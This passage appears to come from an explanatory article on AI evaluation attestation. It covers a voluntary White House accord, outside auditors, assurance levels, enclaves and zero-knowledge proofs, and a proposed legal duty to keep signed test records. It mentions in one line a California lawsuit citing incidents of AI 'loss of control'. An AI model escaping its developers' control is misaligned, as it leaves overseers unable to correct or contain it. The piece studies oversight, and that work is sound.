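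Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. But it is voluntary, and the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, as Tom's Guide points out. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well be right to present them that way, but notes that its announcement doesn't mention Altman's stronger promise from earlier that month. A company can therefore keep the accord's pledge while giving evaluators much less access than an employee has.

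### Should the law require attestation?

Supporters of a legal requirement can point out that a voluntary system lets developers choose which claims to back with evidence. A company might attest to its best results and only describe the rest, and readers couldn't tell whether the missing evidence was too expensive to produce or too embarrassing to publish. If every developer had to provide the same evidence, readers would notice when some was missing.

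Attestation would also help regulators enforce existing laws against false statements, because the records would remain after staff had left. In one such dispute, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

Opponents can reply that the technology isn't ready. Zero-knowledge proofs can't yet cover a long test of an AI agent, and nobody has shown that a developer can prove how it trained a frontier model with reinforcement learning. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, describe AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. A law requiring secure enclaves in 2025 would have made developers use hardware that researchers broke the same year. It would also have let a few chip makers decide whether a developer had complied.

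A requirement would also give developers a stronger reason to favour tests that are easy to attest. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing in general could become a "checkbox exercise", and a valid signature is especially easy to check for.

These objections are strong against a law that requires enclaves or proofs, but much weaker against a duty to keep good records. A law could require developers to keep a signed record of every test they cite in a system card, register each run in an outside log before it starts, and show the files to an auditor on request. Keeping these records needs only ordinary computers and works for long tests as well as short ones. A dishonest developer could still run tests off the record, but it would be breaking the law, and any employee who knew could report it.

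Brundage and colleagues suggest other ways to encourage audits before the technology matures. Governments could require audits of companies that want public contracts, particularly in health and defence. They could also set up an oversight body, modelled on the one for auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. For the two highest assurance levels, the researchers recommend funding research and piloting the methods with the leading developers.
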